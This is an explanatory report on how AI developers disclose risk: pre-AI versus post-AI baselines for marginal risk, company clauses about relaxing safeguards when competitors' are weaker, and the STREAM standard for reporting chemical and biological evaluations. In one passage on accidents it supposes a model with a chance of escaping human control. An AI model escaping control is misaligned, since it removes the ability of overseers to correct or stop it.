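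Independent checks would change industry practice. Experts who worked on the Future of Life Institute index found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that developers paid some of the outside testers.

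## What should companies disclose about the risks of a new model?

To check a company's claim that a new model is safe enough, outsiders need to know what the company compared the model with and how it ran its tests. In 2025, Alaga worked on the comparison in his paper with Chen and on the tests in STREAM.

### Riskier than what?

When deciding whether to release a model, companies often consider its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with some baseline. Marginal risk is easier to estimate than total (absolute) risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are, but the estimate depends on the baseline used.

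Alaga and Chen describe two kinds of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the existing models that add the most to the risk.

Suppose a company tests whether its model helps a novice make a biological weapon. With a pre-AI baseline, it would compare the novice's progress with that of someone using textbooks and a search engine. With a post-AI baseline, it would compare the novice's progress with that of someone using the most helpful model already available. The same model could look alarming in the first comparison and harmless in the second.

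GovAI researchers cite a workshop paper called *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* It has the same two authors and comes from the same conference, so it is almost certainly the same work under another title.

Alaga and Chen reviewed companies' safety frameworks and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Alaga and Chen worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model seem safe while the total risk became unacceptable.

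In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of some catastrophe is close to zero before modern AI. Developers have a rule that no model may add more than one percentage point to that chance, and ten successive models each add half a point.

| Model | Points added, compared with the previous model | Points above the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 1.5 |
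| 10th | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Every model passes when the developers compare it with its predecessor, but the third model would have failed against the pre-AI baseline. By the tenth, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is five percentage points higher than at the start. If it stayed there for a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. A stricter limit would not solve this, since developers could still stay within it by releasing any number of models that each add less risk.

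The total is even easier to miss if developers report the increase in relative terms. The second model doubles the risk and the tenth raises it by only 11%, although both add half a point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had recommended absolute figures for this reason, pointing out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also warned that the right baseline was often unclear, and that companies might behave recklessly because they expected their competitors to.

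Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

A developer could state the baseline in a sentence or two of its model report, the document it publishes about a model and its tests. Reducing the aggregate risk is much harder because no single company is responsible for it. If ten companies had each released one of the models in the example, eight of them would have to withdraw their models or make them safe to bring the risk from five points back to one. Alaga and Schuett had proposed coordinated pausing for a similar problem.

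The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between fixed historical standards and marginal risk assessments, and has warned of "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites Alaga and Chen on the danger that absolute risk could rise undetected across the industry. It also lists the lack of a shared baseline as a difficulty.

### Should a competitor's weak safeguards count?

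A pre-AI baseline can mislead too. If the developer of the tenth model cancels it, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 5 points to 4.5, not to zero. Someone deciding whether to release that model needs to know both the half point it adds and the five-point total.

Some companies have used similar reasoning about safeguards. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk would be small. OpenAI argued that such a competitor would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Google DeepMind said some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

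The argument has some force, because a filter that stops a novice from getting help with a weapon achieves little if the novice can easily use an equally capable model without a filter. Stricter safeguards also take time and money, although no company gave this as a reason in its framework.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an October 2025 GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some references were implicit. Amazon, for instance, compared its models with "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

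The brief reaches much the same conclusion as Alaga and Chen, but it is not independent confirmation. Both of them commented on it, and Anderljung and Jonas Freund are among its authors. (Freund's email address in the brief has the surname Schuett, so he is indeed Alaga's earlier co-author.)

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object when a company lowers its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. To justify this, the company would have to show that the competitor's model is dangerous and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add much to the total risk.

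Companies find it hard to assess the risks of their own models, and harder to assess those of a competitor's. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a competitor's model, and what the competitor has published may be incomplete or exaggerated. Competitors also keep some safeguards confidential, so a company may wrongly conclude that those safeguards don't exist.

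Even with perfect information, the third step depends on the kind of harm. In the biological example, relaxing a filter would leave the total risk unchanged only if three conditions held:

- **Awareness.** The would-be attacker knows about the competitor's less guarded model. Otherwise they may try a more famous one, and fail only because of its filter.
- **Easy switching.** The attacker can move to the other model without much trouble. An open model that they must download and run themselves could be harder to use than a chatbot they already have.
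- **No benefit from combining models.** Two models with different strengths may help an attacker more than either would alone.

Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, but these are judgements rather than measurements. A skilled, well-informed attacker would probably meet the first two, so the companies' argument is stronger for expert attackers than for the novices many biological safeguards are designed to stop.

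It works worst for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms a second group of users. Loss of control is similar. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, and the two might also make each other more dangerous.

Williams and colleagues also describe two ways standards could fall across the industry. One careless developer could trigger a quick race to the bottom, or many small concessions could add up, as in the ten-model example. They doubt that a regulator would let an aviation company cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor's planes had killed more people. Weakening an existing safeguard may also create legal risk, because the company will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

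The companies' case is strongest when anyone can download a comparable model, because there is little point in guarding a model's weights from thieves who can get equally capable ones for free. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow companies to compare their security with that of open models, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether it allows the same comparison for other safeguards.

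### What do the companies' policies say?

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in a section of its *Preparedness Framework v2* on marginal risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the clause's four conditions. Before relaxing its requirements, the company would rigorously confirm that a competitor had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

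The last condition would keep OpenAI's standards above those of its least careful competitor. But OpenAI's minimum standard would still fall whenever that competitor lowered its own, and the framework did not define a "meaningful" increase in risk.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025. The new version still allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

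Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting government authorities. In October 2024 it replaced this with the broader clause about competitors, which no longer appears in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July.

The policy now has rules for arguments based on marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models pose risks anyway. Anthropic must then discuss how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board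 and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the risk report.

Anthropic also promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is small. One of its thresholds covers help with new chemical or biological weapons, and the example baseline for it is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is close to what Alaga and Chen recommended, though there is no sign that Anthropic took it from them.

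However, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the February 2026 rewrite also dropped the original policy's larger promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now says it cannot follow its recommendations for the industry on its own, because if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That reasoning was behind the old clause and is now part of the basis for the whole policy.

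The remaining commitments depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by a threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall level of risk reduction.

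Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation the old clause addressed. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. Whether the commitments now require anything depends on how far ahead Anthropic is and how safe its competitors are. Outsiders can't judge either without better disclosure from several companies.

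Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, provides some of that disclosure. It divides its case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) into separate claims and lists limitations, so a critic can challenge a particular step. But the main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", so nobody could add up the risks across ten models.

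### How should companies report their tests?

A company may state its baseline and still not give readers enough information to judge its evidence. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting one kind of dangerous capability evaluation. They published it in August after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use it as a template for their model reports, and outsiders can use it to score them.

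The first version of the standard covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It does not score red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps human participants, although an appendix gives preliminary advice on those studies.

STREAM has six categories of criteria. Each row below gives one of the questions in simplified form.

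| Category | A question about the report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would show that the model does or doesn't have the dangerous capability? |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | How many questions are in the test? |
| Model elicitation | Which safeguards were active during the test? |
| Model performance | How uncertain is the score, and how many times did the developer run the test? |
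| Baseline performance | How well did people do on the same test? |
| Results interpretation | What evidence would show that the developer's conclusion is wrong? |

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It matters whether safeguards were active during testing because they can lower a model's score by making it refuse questions it could have answered.

"Baseline" here means a comparison point for one test score, usually the performance of human experts. This is narrower than its meaning in the paper with Chen, where it describes the world without the new model.

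Scorers assess each benchmark separately on the first five categories and apply the sixth once to the whole report. A report partially satisfies a criterion if it contains the minimum information for it, and satisfies the criterion if it also contains all or most of the details required for full credit. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as one set for tests graded by people and another for tests graded by an AI model. At most 23 therefore apply to a typical benchmark.

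Like the transparency criterion in the earlier rubric, the STREAM score measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for a thorough account of an easy test that has little to do with making a weapon. A high score is still useful because it means experts have enough information to tell whether the test is poor.

McCaslin and colleagues compare their standard to medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which set out what a clinical trial report should contain. They also mention scandals in other industries, such as Merck's concealment of worrying data about its drug Vioxx and Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests. A reporting standard would do more to prevent selective reporting than fraud, since a company willing to rig a test could also fill in the template dishonestly.

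Disclosing some details of a test could help people misuse AI. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The third party then writes a statement for the report, and a scorer can give credit for the missing information. Readers have to trust this statement, so the third party's independence matters a great deal.

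### How good were the reports in 2025?

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so reporting across the industry is probably worse than the results suggest.

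For most benchmarks, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were well qualified to apply it, but other people might reach different scores.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were partially satisfied by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. No report gave an example question from a benchmark, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

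Scores for individual benchmarks were lower than the combined figure. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory benchmark, but only 8 of 22 for another test. The Claude report's best result for a single benchmark was 11 of 23, and Gemini's was 5 of 19. Each company could have improved its report by copying the others. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

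Google DeepMind left out human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

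The o3 report shows that the choice of test can also distort a comparison with an earlier model. On the version of the virology test that OpenAI used, in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On a harder version that the test's creators later recommended, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. A company relying on that version would have estimated the marginal risk of o3 as zero, whatever baseline it declared.

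The Claude report gave no example from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or difficult reasoning. Reed and colleagues think a company could publish one question with the sensitive parts removed, which would reveal little and not spoil the rest of the test.

These results describe spring 2025, and all three companies have released much stronger models since. McCaslin and colleagues intended to update STREAM and thought it would be fairly easy to extend it to areas such as cybersecurity, but no second version seems to have appeared. It is also unclear whether any developer used the standard in 2026.

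Anthropic's current policy has an arrangement for sensitive details similar to STREAM's. An outside reviewer receives a risk report with almost nothing removed and comments publicly on whether it contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, and whether the company was right to withhold what it did. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for income. But the policy requires this review only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information an outside researcher would need to assess the risk.
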